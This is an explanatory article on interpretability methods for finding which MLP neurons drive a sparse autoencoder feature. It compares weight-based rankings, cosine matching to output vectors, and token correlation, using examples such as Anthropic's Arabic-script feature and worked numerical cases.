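# Which neurons drive a sparse autoencoder feature

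## Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a combination of features. Each feature is inactive on most text and active on a particular kind that people can often describe in a few words, such as DNA sequences, Hebrew script, or the word "the" in a physics text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, train SAEs because a model's own units, called neurons, tend to be much harder to describe.

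One such feature is active on Arabic script. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found it in a very small language model and labelled it A/1/3450 (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023). Arabic text makes up only 0.13% of the model's training tokens (the words and word fragments a language model takes in), but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The SAE computes this feature from the activity of 512 neurons. Which of these neurons make the feature fire on Arabic text depends on what we mean by "make it fire".

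### The MLP layer and its neurons

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, keeps a vector called the residual stream for each token. Each of its blocks has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which works on each token separately. Both layers read the residual stream and add their results back to it.

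The MLP layer multiplies its input by a matrix that expands it into a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, the down-projection, which returns it to the width of the residual stream. The neurons are the entries of the longer vector after the nonlinearity. Bricken and colleagues' model has a single block with 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 numbers. Its nonlinearity is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B expands 4,096 numbers into 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 blocks, so it has close to 460,000 neurons. Each neuron corresponds to one column of the down-projection, called its output vector. When the neuron is active, the layer adds that vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation.

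Most recent open models use a gated version of this layer. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with SwiGLU, the commonest kind. A gated layer expands its input twice, with a gate matrix and an up matrix, and multiplies the two results entry by entry (the ⊙ below):

MLP(x) = W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

A single neuron's activation is a = σ(g) · u, where g is the gate value and u is the up value. The function σ is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is very negative. Because u can be positive or negative, a gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative, unlike a ReLU neuron's, which is never below zero. When the activation is negative, the layer subtracts the neuron's output vector.

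Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the example of a neuron whose gate responds to "the next word is a verb" and whose up and output vectors both point in the direction for the word "review". When the model is predicting a verb and its hidden state already points towards "review", the neuron adds more of "review". If the hidden state instead points away from "review", the neuron's activation is negative and it pushes "review" down further. They also point out that flipping the signs of both the up vector and the output vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. An activation of −3 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which way the output vector points.

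Negative activations are no rarity. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that strong positive and strong negative activations are about equally common in gated models, nearly all of them with a positive gate value. They also worked out what each sign responds to. For large g, σ(g) is roughly g, so a ≈ g · u, and the direction of input to which the neuron is most sensitive is

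u · w_gate + g · w_up

where w_gate and w_up are the neuron's rows of the two matrices. When g and u are of similar size, this points along w_up + w_gate if u is positive and along w_up − w_gate if u is negative. The two rows are close to perpendicular in the models they surveyed, which makes these two directions close to perpendicular as well. A gated neuron therefore behaves much like two units that share a name, and Shabalin and Piotrowski count it as two. Any list of the neurons behind a feature in such a model needs a sign next to each neuron.

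### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and the privileged basis

Many neurons respond to more than one kind of text, and researchers call them polysemantic. One neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model, for example, is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. There would be little need for SAEs if each neuron (or each half of a gated neuron) responded to only one kind of text.

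A popular explanation is superposition, in which the layer represents more features than it has neurons, each as its own combination of neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network represented extra features as overlapping directions. Overlap causes interference because an active feature also produces a faint signal for its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together and a ReLU can remove the faint signals. On this account, a polysemantic neuron is one that belongs to several combinations. Lists of the neurons behind real features provide some of the evidence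 for judging how far this account holds.

A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues show this with a hypothetical model that has one neuron, which is either on or off. The model faces four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, only one of which holds at a time, and each is followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ · ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the second neuron, which is polysemantic although the model has nothing in superposition. The same group had also trained models in which only one neuron was active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. Inferring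 polysemanticity from superposition is safer, because a layer with more features than neurons must have some neurons that correspond to more than one feature, as the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes.

A neuron is only one coordinate of a vector, and the vector space has endlessly many other directions, so it isn't obvious why neurons deserve special attention. Elhage and colleagues explain why with the idea of a privileged basis, a coordinate system that the architecture singles out. Word embeddings, the vectors with which a model first represents its tokens, have no privileged basis, because multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse changes the coordinates but not what the model computes.

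Rotating MLP activations before the nonlinearity and rotating them back afterwards can change the result, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The neuron coordinates are therefore a privileged basis, which makes it sensible to ask whether features line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they do.

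### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE takes the activation vector x for one token, turns it into feature activations, and rebuilds x from them. In Bricken and colleagues' version the encoder computes the activation of feature i as

f_i(x) = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)_i

and the decoder rebuilds the vector as

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Row i of the matrix W_e is the feature's encoder vector. The SAE subtracts a fixed vector b_d from x, multiplies each entry of the result by the matching entry of the encoder vector, adds up the products and adds the feature's bias from b_e. This sum is the pre-activation. If it is negative, ReLU sets the feature to zero. The vector d_i is the feature's decoder vector and has length 1. The vector b is the same b_d, which the SAE adds back.

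The dictionary usually has many more features than x has entries. For their 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on about 8 billion activation vectors. The Arabic feature comes from one with 4,096. With that many features there are countless ways to rebuild the same x, and the training loss has to select among them:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x)

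Here x̂ is the reconstructed vector. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second, the L1 penalty, penalises the total activation of all features. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1. A dictionary with one feature per neuron reconstructs this with two features at 1, for a total of 2. A single feature that points diagonally between the two neurons reconstructs it with an activation of 1.41. The L1 penalty therefore favours giving the pair its own feature if the two neurons often fire together. The decoder vectors have a fixed length because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder vectors to compensate.

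According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a larger λ leaves fewer features active but loses information, while a smaller λ reconstructs x better but gives features that are harder to interpret. The penalty also makes feature activations too low. If one feature alone should have strength s, the value that minimises (s − f)² + λf is s − λ/2. Later designs try to avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps the K largest activations, and a Gated SAE uses separate calculations for whether a feature is active and how strongly. In a TopK SAE, a neuron can switch a feature off without changing that feature's pre-activation, by raising competing features.

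A feature's decoder vector is the pattern of activity that the feature represents. Its encoder vector is the set of weights used to detect that pattern and distinguish it from similar ones. For example, in a hypothetical layer of three neurons, feature P represents neurons 1 and 2 firing together, and feature Q represents neurons 2 and 3 firing together. If P's encoder vector were the same as its decoder vector, P would partly fire whenever Q's pattern occurred, because both patterns include neuron 2. A weight of −1 on neuron 3 in P's encoder vector prevents this. Neuron 3 then has a strong effect on P, even though it is not part of the pattern P represents.

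In real SAEs, a feature's encoder and decoder vectors can point in different directions. Bricken and colleagues describe three features for different types of base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits) whose decoder vectors are similar but whose encoder vectors are further apart. Neel Nanda replicated the work on another one-layer model, in results published alongside the original paper, and found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. A list of "the neurons with the largest weights" can therefore depend on which of the two vectors one uses.

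### Where the autoencoder sits

So far x has been the vector of neuron activations. This is the easy case because entry 489 of the encoder vector is the weight on neuron 489, and the pre-activation is a sum with one term per neuron, plus a constant.

Many SAEs sit elsewhere. An SAE on the MLP layer's output reads the vector that comes out of the down-projection, and no coordinate of that vector is a neuron. To find a neuron's weight one has to follow it through the down-projection. If neuron n has activation a_n and output vector w_n, and e is the feature's encoder vector, the neuron adds

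a_n · (w_n · e)

to the pre-activation. The dot product in brackets takes the place of the encoder weight. It is large when the neuron writes in the direction that the feature reads.

With an SAE on the residual stream, the same formula gives the direct effect of any neuron in any earlier block. Neurons account for only part of the pre-activation, because the residual stream also holds the token embedding and the outputs of the attention layers. The formula also leaves out how a neuron in an early block changes what later blocks compute. Some architectures, such as Google's Gemma 3, normalise the MLP output before adding it to the stream, and Shabalin and Piotrowski have to correct for this before they can compare weights.

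The choice of coordinates affects how many units are needed to account for a model's behavior. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of units that suffice for Llama 3.1 8B to choose the right verb form after a subject ("The parents are", "The parent is"). They set every unit outside the set to its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference remained. Sets of neurons could be about 100 times smaller than sets of MLP output coordinates, even though the MLP output is just the neuron activations multiplied by a matrix. They hypothesize that the privileged basis is the reason, which seems plausible.

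The coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons, but a few of them stand out more than theory predicts. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found extreme values in a few coordinates of a 200-million-parameter model, between 20 and 60 out of 1,280 in a typical layer. Models trained with random rotations around the stream did just as well, so the preferred coordinates seem to be a side effect. They provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, a training algorithm that rescales the update of each weight separately. A follow-up on LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that the preference disappears when plain stochastic gradient descent replaces Adam.

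Transcoders change the relationship altogether. An SAE rebuilds the vector it reads. A transcoder reads the MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output, again through a large set of sparse features. In the form that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained, the equations are

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

where x is the MLP input, z holds the feature activations, and training minimises ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² plus an L1 penalty on z. The result is a wide, sparse stand-in for the layer: the transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each. A transcoder feature never reads the neurons of its own layer. It computes from the same input, in parallel with them, so setting one of those neurons to zero leaves the feature exactly where it was. One can still ask which neuron the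 feature resembles, and whether neurons in earlier layers feed it.

### Four meanings of "drives"

"This neuron drives this feature" can thus be a claim about weights, about activity over many tokens, about one particular token, or about an experiment. An example with made-up numbers shows how much these claims can differ. Suppose an SAE is trained on MLP activations, and one of its features has a value of 1.18 on an Arabic token. The biases and the neurons other than A, B and C together add −0.5, and those three neurons are as follows.

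| Neuron | Encoder weight | Correlation with the feature | Activation on this token | Contribution | Feature with the neuron at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 1.50 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0 | 1.18 |

Neuron A has the largest weight, though it is barely active here. Weights are easy to read because they require no text, but they don't measure how active a neuron gets.

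Neuron C's activity is the most similar to the feature's. The usual measure of similarity is token correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is the Pearson correlation between the neuron's and the feature's activations over a large sample of tokens. C fires on nearly the same text as the feature, so it would make a good Arabic detector, but it has no influence on the feature.

On this token neuron B makes the largest contribution, its weight times its activation. On a different Arabic token the order could change.

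Ablating a neuron means setting its activation to zero or to its average and recomputing the feature. Bricken and colleagues also ablate features, by subtracting f_i(x) d_i from x, but that measures a feature's effect on the model's predictions, not which neurons activated it. For an SAE on the neurons themselves, ablation to zero lowers the pre-activation by exactly the neuron's contribution, but the ReLU can make the feature drop by less. Without B, the pre-activation would be −0.32, so the feature drops by 1.18 rather than 1.5. Ablation to the average measures the effect of the neuron's departure from its usual level, which can be a fairer test for a neuron that is never really off. When the feature is further from the neuron, contribution and ablation can give completely different results. A neuron in block 3 may add nothing directly to a residual-stream feature in block 20 and still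 determine whether it fires, through the attention heads and neurons in between.

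## Ranking neurons by their weight in a feature

If the SAE was trained on neuron activations, a feature's decoder vector has one entry per neuron. The quickest way to list the neurons behind the feature is to sort these entries by absolute value and take the top few, which can be done without running any text through the model. Sometimes one neuron dominates. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (Nanda, 2023) describes an example of this in a feature for headlines and title-case text.

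The Arabic feature is spread across more neurons. Bricken and colleagues found 27 neurons with coefficients of at least 0.1 in absolute value, and the three largest by that measure are negative. Because the decoder vector has length 1, its 512 squared coefficients add up to 1. If all neurons had equal weight, each coefficient would be about 0.044 in absolute value, so 0.1 is only a little more than twice the even share. A top-ten list would leave out 17 of these 27 neurons. Such a list is a fair summary only when the vector is concentrated on a few neurons.

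### What a negative coefficient means

The largest decoder entries by magnitude for the Arabic feature are negative, even though a ReLU neuron's activation is never below zero. This is possible because the feature contributes only one term to the sum that reconstructs the activation. Suppose the SAE's bias contributes 0.3 to a neuron and another active feature adds 0.5. If the Arabic feature has an activation of 2 and a coefficient of −0.4 for this neuron, it subtracts 0.8, and the reconstructed activation is zero. A negative decoder coefficient marks a neuron that is less active, when the feature is active, than the rest of the reconstruction would suggest. Sorting by signed value would put these neurons at the bottom of the list, including the Arabic feature's top three by magnitude.

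In an encoder vector, a negative weight means the neuron's activity counts against the feature, as with neuron 3 in the earlier example of features P and Q. Such a neuron can be silent on all the text where the feature fires and still help keep the feature from firing on other text.

With a gated neuron, a negative decoder coefficient may simply mean that the feature goes with the neuron's negative side.

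### Decoder weights or encoder weights

Sorting the encoder vector in the same way may produce quite a different list. Nanda uses the decoder vector because he expects it to be closer to the feature's "true" direction. In his account, the encoder vector departs from that direction because it has to detect the feature amid interference from other features.

The argument is easiest to follow in symbols. Suppose the activation vector is a sum of features, x = Σ z_j d_j, where z_j is the strength of feature j and d_j is its decoder vector. Multiplying x by the encoder vector e_i of feature i gives

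e_i · x = z_i (e_i · d_i) + Σ_{j≠i} z_j (e_i · d_j)

The first term is the signal and the sum is interference. If all decoder vectors were at right angles, using d_i as the encoder vector would eliminate the interference. A dictionary with more features than neurons cannot have all its decoder vectors at right angles, so some other encoder vector will usually do better. Interference can also be asymmetric. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) points out that the effect of feature j on the encoder score of feature i depends on e_i · d_j, which can differ from e_j · d_i, although the overlap between the two decoder vectors is the same in both directions.

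Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, R and S, with decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). For R's encoder vector to give 0 on S's decoder vector, the two must be at right angles. The encoder vector (1, −1.33) meets this condition and gives 1 on R's decoder vector. Neuron 2 has the largest weight by magnitude in this encoder vector but zero weight in R's decoder vector. The cosine similarity between R's encoder and decoder vectors is 0.6.

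If a feature's encoder avoids responding to one rival feature, and the two features' decoder vectors have cosine similarity c, the cosine between the feature's own encoder and decoder vectors falls to √(1 − c²). A single rival would need a similarity of 0.87 to bring that cosine down to Nanda's median of 0.5. About 19 rivals with a similarity of 0.2 each would have the same effect if their decoder vectors were at right angles to one another. At a cosine of 0.5, only a quarter of the encoder vector's squared length lies along the decoder vector.

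The figure leaves out the roughly 60% of Nanda's 16,384 features that fire on fewer than one token in 10,000. The remaining values seem to form two groups, a large one around 0.5 and another around 0.75, and he doesn't know why. He also reports a bug that let the lengths of the decoder vectors drift during training. Cosine similarity ignores length, but the bug may have affected which vectors the SAE learned.

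Among the rare features that the median leaves out, a feature's encoder and decoder vectors are almost unrelated. The encoder vectors nearly all point the same way (97.5% have a cosine similarity above 0.95 with their average), while the decoder vectors have very little direction in common. Sorting by encoder weight would therefore give nearly the same neurons for more than half the dictionary. Nanda could not interpret the shared direction. A commenter on his post suggested that these features are slowly dying and that their encoder vectors have settled on a direction that keeps them off most of the time. If so, we would learn little about these features from ranking neurons by either vector.

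Other measurements fit the interference argument. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean encoder-decoder cosine of 0.57 for an SAE trained on embeddings. The cosine tends to be lower for features that closely resemble another feature, as expected if the encoder vector has to distinguish between them. Another commenter on Nanda's post compared the decoder vectors of his more frequent features with one another and found that their cosine similarities had a variance of about 0.002, four times the value for random directions. These features overlap more than random directions do, so there is more interference for the encoder to reduce.

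The size of the gap varies between SAEs. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) found that the average cosine between the two vectors was about 0.8 in most layers of Google's Gemma 2 9B and about 0.55 in its early layers. It was much lower throughout Llama 3.1 8B than in Gemma. Their SAEs read the residual stream, so the entries of these vectors are not neurons, but the same choice between the two vectors arises. Liu and Deng treat a feature as the pair, with one vector reading from the stream and the other writing to it.

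Their results for Llama show that looking at only one of a feature's vectors can miss a coherent group of tokens that the other picks out. They compared each encoder vector with the model's token embeddings to see which input tokens it responds to, and each decoder vector with the matrix that turns the residual stream into next-token scores to see which output tokens it promotes. In the first few layers, many encoder vectors picked out a coherent group of tokens, but almost no decoder vectors did. The share of encoder vectors that did so was negligible after the first third of the model, while the share of decoder vectors was over half by the last layer.

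Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that the decoder direction specifies what a feature represents, while the activation computed by the encoder only measures how much of it is present. They therefore use decoder vectors to judge whether two features are duplicates. This seems reasonable for deciding what a feature represents, but it doesn't show whether the feature ever fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that a TopK SAE can learn a decoder vector in the right place while the matching encoder output is almost never among the k largest, so the feature rarely activates.

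If "drives" means "makes it fire", the encoder list is the more direct answer. However, some of its top neurons, like neuron 2 in the example, may be there only because their weights keep a similar feature's pattern from activating this one.

### The scale of a neuron

Neither list accounts for the arbitrary scale of a neuron's activation. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c makes its activation c times as large on every token. If we also divide its output vector by c, the layer adds exactly the same vector to the residual stream as before. In a gated layer, the activation is σ(g) · u, so multiplying the neuron's row of the up matrix by c also multiplies its activation by c.

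The rescaled model makes the same predictions, but the SAE now receives different activations. For every feature to fire exactly as before, the neuron's encoder weight must be divided by c. For the reconstruction to match the larger activations, the neuron's decoder coefficient and its entry in the bias b_d must be multiplied by c. Here is what happens to a feature with two neurons when c is 4 for neuron 2.

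| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 2, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation on one token | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Length of output vector | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Decoder coefficient | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Encoder weight | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Encoder weight times activation | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Before the change, neuron 1 leads the decoder list and neuron 2 leads the encoder list. Afterwards the two swap places, although the model and the feature behave as before. Shrinking the decoder vector back to length 1 divides both coefficients by the same number, so it doesn't restore the order. Weight times activation stays the same because the two factors of 4 cancel.

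An SAE trained from scratch on the rescaled activations would probably learn different features. The same relative error on neuron 2 would add sixteen times as much to the squared-error loss as before, so training would tend to devote more features to that neuron.

In a gated layer, c can also be negative. The sign flip that Gerstner and Schütze point out is the case c = −1. It also reverses the signs of the neuron's decoder coefficient and encoder weight.

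The argument is exact for ReLU and gated layers but not for Nanda's model, which has no gate and uses GELU, a smooth nonlinearity for which GELU(4g) is not 4 · GELU(g). Even so, two neurons in that model need not have activations of similar size.

Bricken and colleagues looked for the neurons with the largest weights in a feature's decoder vector. In rare cases this missed a seemingly similar neuron that they could find by correlation, and they suggest that neurons' different activation scales may be the reason. The problem is likely to be worse for lists that mix neurons from several layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated how large an activation must be to rank among the strongest in its layer, and in Qwen 3 this threshold rises about tenfold from early to late layers.

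There are at least two ways to correct for scale. One is to multiply each decoder coefficient by the length of the neuron's output vector and divide each encoder weight by it. In the table, this gives neuron 2 a corrected decoder coefficient of 0.6 and a corrected encoder weight of 0.9, before and after rescaling. The other is to divide each decoder coefficient by the standard deviation of the neuron's activation and multiply each encoder weight by it. For the decoder, the output-vector correction measures how much the neuron's share of the pattern adds to the residual stream, while the standard-deviation correction measures how unusual that level of activity is for the neuron. A neuron that rarely activates could rank high under the standard-deviation correction and low under the output-vector correction. Computing standard deviations also requires running the model on text, and avoiding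 that is the main convenience of ranking by weight.

### Directions that cannot affect the model

Even with the right scale, a large decoder coefficient doesn't necessarily mean that the neuron's part in the feature matters to the model. Nanda's model has 2,048 neurons and an MLP output of 512 numbers, so the down-projection must send at least 1,536 dimensions, or three quarters of the space, to zero. These dimensions form the null space, and adding any vector from the null space to the neurons' activations leaves the layer's output unchanged. The proportion is the same in Bricken and colleagues' model (384 of 512 dimensions) and about 71% in Llama 3.1 8B.

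This doesn't mean that three quarters of the neurons are useless, because a single neuron lies in the null space only if its output vector is zero. The null space consists mostly of combinations of neurons whose effects cancel. For example, if two neurons have identical output vectors, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 doesn't change the output. A feature with coefficients of 0.71 and −0.71 on these two neurons would have both at the top of its ranking, but its decoder vector would have no effect on the rest of the model.

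The SAE's training does not discourage such features, because the reconstruction error counts all dimensions of the activations equally. Nanda found that a significant fraction of each encoder and decoder vector lies in the down-projection's null space. If the down-projection kept a random set of 512 dimensions, this fraction would average 75%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. The real fractions vary much more, so some features have much more influence on the output than others whose vectors have the same length.

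The encoder of an SAE on neuron activations takes its input before the down-projection, so activity in the null space can switch a feature on even though it never reaches the rest of the model. The encoder list would then be right about which neurons make the feature fire, but we would learn little from it about what the model uses.

Removing the null-space part of the decoder vector before sorting neurons by weight fixes some errors but can introduce others. For the two neurons with identical output vectors, it correctly turns (0.71, −0.71) into (0, 0). But it also turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5), which adds a neuron to the list that may never be active when the feature is.

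Nanda suggests training the SAE on the MLP layer's output instead. An SAE with the same number of features would be a quarter of the size, and it would use none of its capacity on activity that the down-projection discards. He guesses that the features would be much the same, but he had the idea only after training his own SAEs on the neurons.

### Matching features to output vectors

The vectors of an SAE on the MLP output have no entries for individual neurons, so one cannot rank neurons by sorting the entries. For the encoder vector e, one can instead sort neurons by the dot product w_n · e, where w_n is the neuron's output vector. This dot product is an exact substitute for the missing entry.

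The decoder vector d has no equally exact substitute. We would like to know which neuron activations produce d, but in a model the size of Nanda's that means solving 512 equations with 2,048 unknowns. There are endlessly many solutions, and they differ by vectors in the null space. What we can do is take each neuron separately and measure how closely its output vector points in the direction of d:

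cos(w_n, d) = (w_n · d) / (‖w_n‖ ‖d‖)

The same formula works with e in place of d. Rescaling a neuron changes the length of w_n, which doesn't affect the cosine, but a negative c also flips the cosine's sign. The raw product w_n · e depends on the neuron's scale, like any other encoder weight.

Cosine similarity ignores the length of a neuron's output vector, so it can rank a neuron above another that adds more in the feature's direction, d. Suppose d is (1, 0), one neuron's output vector is (0.1, 0) and another's is (3, 4). The first has a cosine of 1 and the second a cosine of 0.6. At equal activations, however, the second neuron adds thirty times as much in the direction of d, along with a good deal in another direction. A high cosine shows that a neuron adds little outside the feature's direction, so cosine is a good test of whether the feature copies the neuron but a poorer guide to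 which neurons contribute most in that direction.

High cosines are unlikely to arise by chance. Gemma 3 4B's MLP output has 2,560 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. Even the best match among the layer's 10,240 neurons would probably be below 0.1. Real vectors are not random, so this is only a rough guide to what counts as a small value.

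Shabalin and Piotrowski used this kind of matching on SAEs with 262,144 features, trained on the MLP output of layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They compared each feature's encoder and decoder vectors with the neurons' output vectors, ignoring the sign because a gated neuron can write in either direction. With a cutoff of 0.5, one of several they used, both vectors matched the same neuron for 4.39% of the features, or about 11,500.

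A feature can fail the encoder half of this test because of its neighbours in the dictionary, even if it copies a neuron exactly. If another feature has a similar decoder vector, interference tilts the first feature's encoder vector away from the neuron's output vector, as it did for feature R. A transcoder's encoder reads the MLP layer's input, so its encoder vectors have to be compared with the neuron's input weights, and only its decoder vectors with the neuron's output vector.

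Gemma 3's normalisation of the MLP output adds a complication because it multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied transcoders that predict the normalised output, so they divide each coordinate of a decoder vector by the corresponding factor before comparing directions. Without this step, a few neurons or features aligned with the factors dominated one of their comparisons between the transcoder and the layer. An encoder vector that reads the normalised output needs each coordinate multiplied by that factor instead, because the neuron's signal is normalised before it reaches the encoder.

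How closely a neuron's output vector matches d doesn't show when the neuron is active. Even a neuron whose output vector points exactly along d may be inactive on all the text where the feature fires, while other neurons jointly produce that direction.

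## Ranking neurons by correlation across tokens

To find out whether a neuron is active when a feature is, one has to run the model on text and compare their activations. Token correlation does this with the Pearson formula. If the feature's activation on token t is f_t, the neuron's is a_t, and f̄ and ā are their averages, then

r = Σ_t (f_t − f̄)(a_t − ā) / √( Σ_t (f_t − f̄)² · Σ_t (a_t − ā)² )

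The correlation r is 1 if the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, close to 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if the neuron tends to be less active when the feature fires. Multiplying the neuron's activation by a positive number scales the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so r does not depend on the neuron's scale. To rank the neurons, one calculates r for each and sorts by it.

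### Running sums

For the 512 neurons and 4,096 features behind the Arabic example, storing all activations on 41 million tokens would take about 189 billion numbers. Fortunately, the formula can be rewritten so that nothing needs storing except sums:

r = (S_fa − S_f S_a / N) / √( (S_ff − S_f² / N)(S_aa − S_a² / N) )

N is the number of tokens, S_f and S_a are the sums of the two activations, S_ff and S_aa are the sums of their squares, and S_fa is the sum of their products. After each batch of text, the program updates the sums and discards the activations. Only S_fa needs a separate number for every feature-neuron pair, about 2.1 million here.

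*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) uses this method to correlate the neurons of separately trained models over 100 million tokens, whose activations would have taken 36 petabytes to store. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) uses it to compare each SAE feature before and after quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. To check the code, that paper also correlates the original activations with themselves, which gives 1 to six decimal places for every active feature.

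The number of pairs can still be a problem. For all the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an SAE with 131,072 features would need about 60 billion values of S_fa, or 240 gigabytes at four bytes each. Restricting the search to one layer or a few features makes the number manageable.

The choice of tokens also matters, because a few extreme activations can dominate the correlation. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on 1,000 out of a million tokens and 0 on the rest, and an unrelated neuron has a standard deviation of 1. Adding one token on which the feature reaches 50 and the neuron reaches 500 raises their correlation from about 0 to 0.28. Such extremes often come from the first token of a text. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* excludes beginning-of-sequence, padding and newline tokens.

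A gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. If the feature fires on text where the activation is strongly negative, r is negative, and a search for the highest r will miss the neuron. If the feature fires on both strongly positive and strongly negative activations, the two can cancel in r. Treating the positive and negative sides as separate units avoids both problems.

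### Why correlation found neurons that the weights missed

Bricken and colleagues wanted to check that the Arabic feature was not just a copy of one neuron. The feature had sizeable decoder coefficients on 27 neurons, but those neurons could largely cancel one another and leave a sharpened version of a single neuron's activity. The team therefore looked for the neuron whose activations correlated best with the feature's. They found this more reliable than looking for the largest decoder coefficients, which in earlier experiments had missed neurons in rare cases that they don't describe.

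A little algebra supports their suggestion that differences in activation scale may be the reason. For an SAE on neuron activations, we can put the reconstruction x ≈ b + Σ_j f_j d_j into the definition of correlation. Leaving out reconstruction error, the correlation between feature i and neuron n is

r_in ≈ (s_i / s_n) d_in + Σ_{j≠i} ρ_ij (s_j / s_n) d_jn

Here d_in is feature i's decoder coefficient for neuron n, each s is a standard deviation, and ρ_ij is the correlation between features i and j. The first term is the decoder coefficient divided by the neuron's standard deviation, times s_i, which is the same for all neurons and so doesn't affect the ranking. Dividing by the neuron's standard deviation is one of the two corrections for scale in the previous section. If one neuron varies a tenth as much as another, it can have the same correlation with the feature even though its coefficient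 is only a tenth as large. Sorting by raw coefficient would put it far down the list.

The remaining terms come from other features that tend to fire at the same time. A neuron with a modest coefficient in each of several such features can correlate highly with all of them, so scale is not the only possible reason the coefficients missed some neurons.

### When the neuron fires on much more than the feature

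A low correlation doesn't mean that the neuron is usually silent when the feature fires. Suppose both are either on or off. The feature fires on a share p of tokens, always inside the larger share q on which the neuron fires. The average of their product is then p, so their covariance is p − pq, and their variances are p(1 − p) and q(1 − q). Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives

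r = √( p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) )

For a feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens, the correlation falls quickly as the neuron becomes more active elsewhere.

| Share of tokens on which the neuron fires | Correlation with the feature |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.00 |
| 0.2% | 0.71 |
| 1% | 0.31 |
| 2% | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.03 |

In every row, the neuron fires whenever the feature does. But when the neuron fires on 2% of tokens, the feature is active on only one in twenty of them, and r is 0.22.

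Bricken and colleagues describe correlation as a joint measure of sensitivity and specificity. For two on/off units that both fire rarely, their correlation is close to the square root of the product of two shares, the share of the feature's tokens on which the neuron fires and the share of the neuron's tokens on which the feature fires. In the 2% case, these are 100% and 5%. A second neuron that fires on only a tenth of the feature's tokens, and nowhere else, has shares of 10% and 100%. Its correlation is 0.32, so it ranks above the first neuron. If the feature has a large encoder weight on the first neuron, this ranking is misleading about what makes the feature fire.

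Real activations vary in strength, which can change the correlation substantially. If the first neuron is five times as active on the feature's tokens as on its other active tokens, the correlation rises from 0.22 to 0.76. If it is half as active, the correlation drops to 0.11. A polysemantic neuron can therefore correlate well with the feature it responds to most strongly and poorly with the others.

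### What counts as a high correlation

For an on/off feature, r can also be written as

r = √(p(1 − p)) · (m_on − m_off) / s_n

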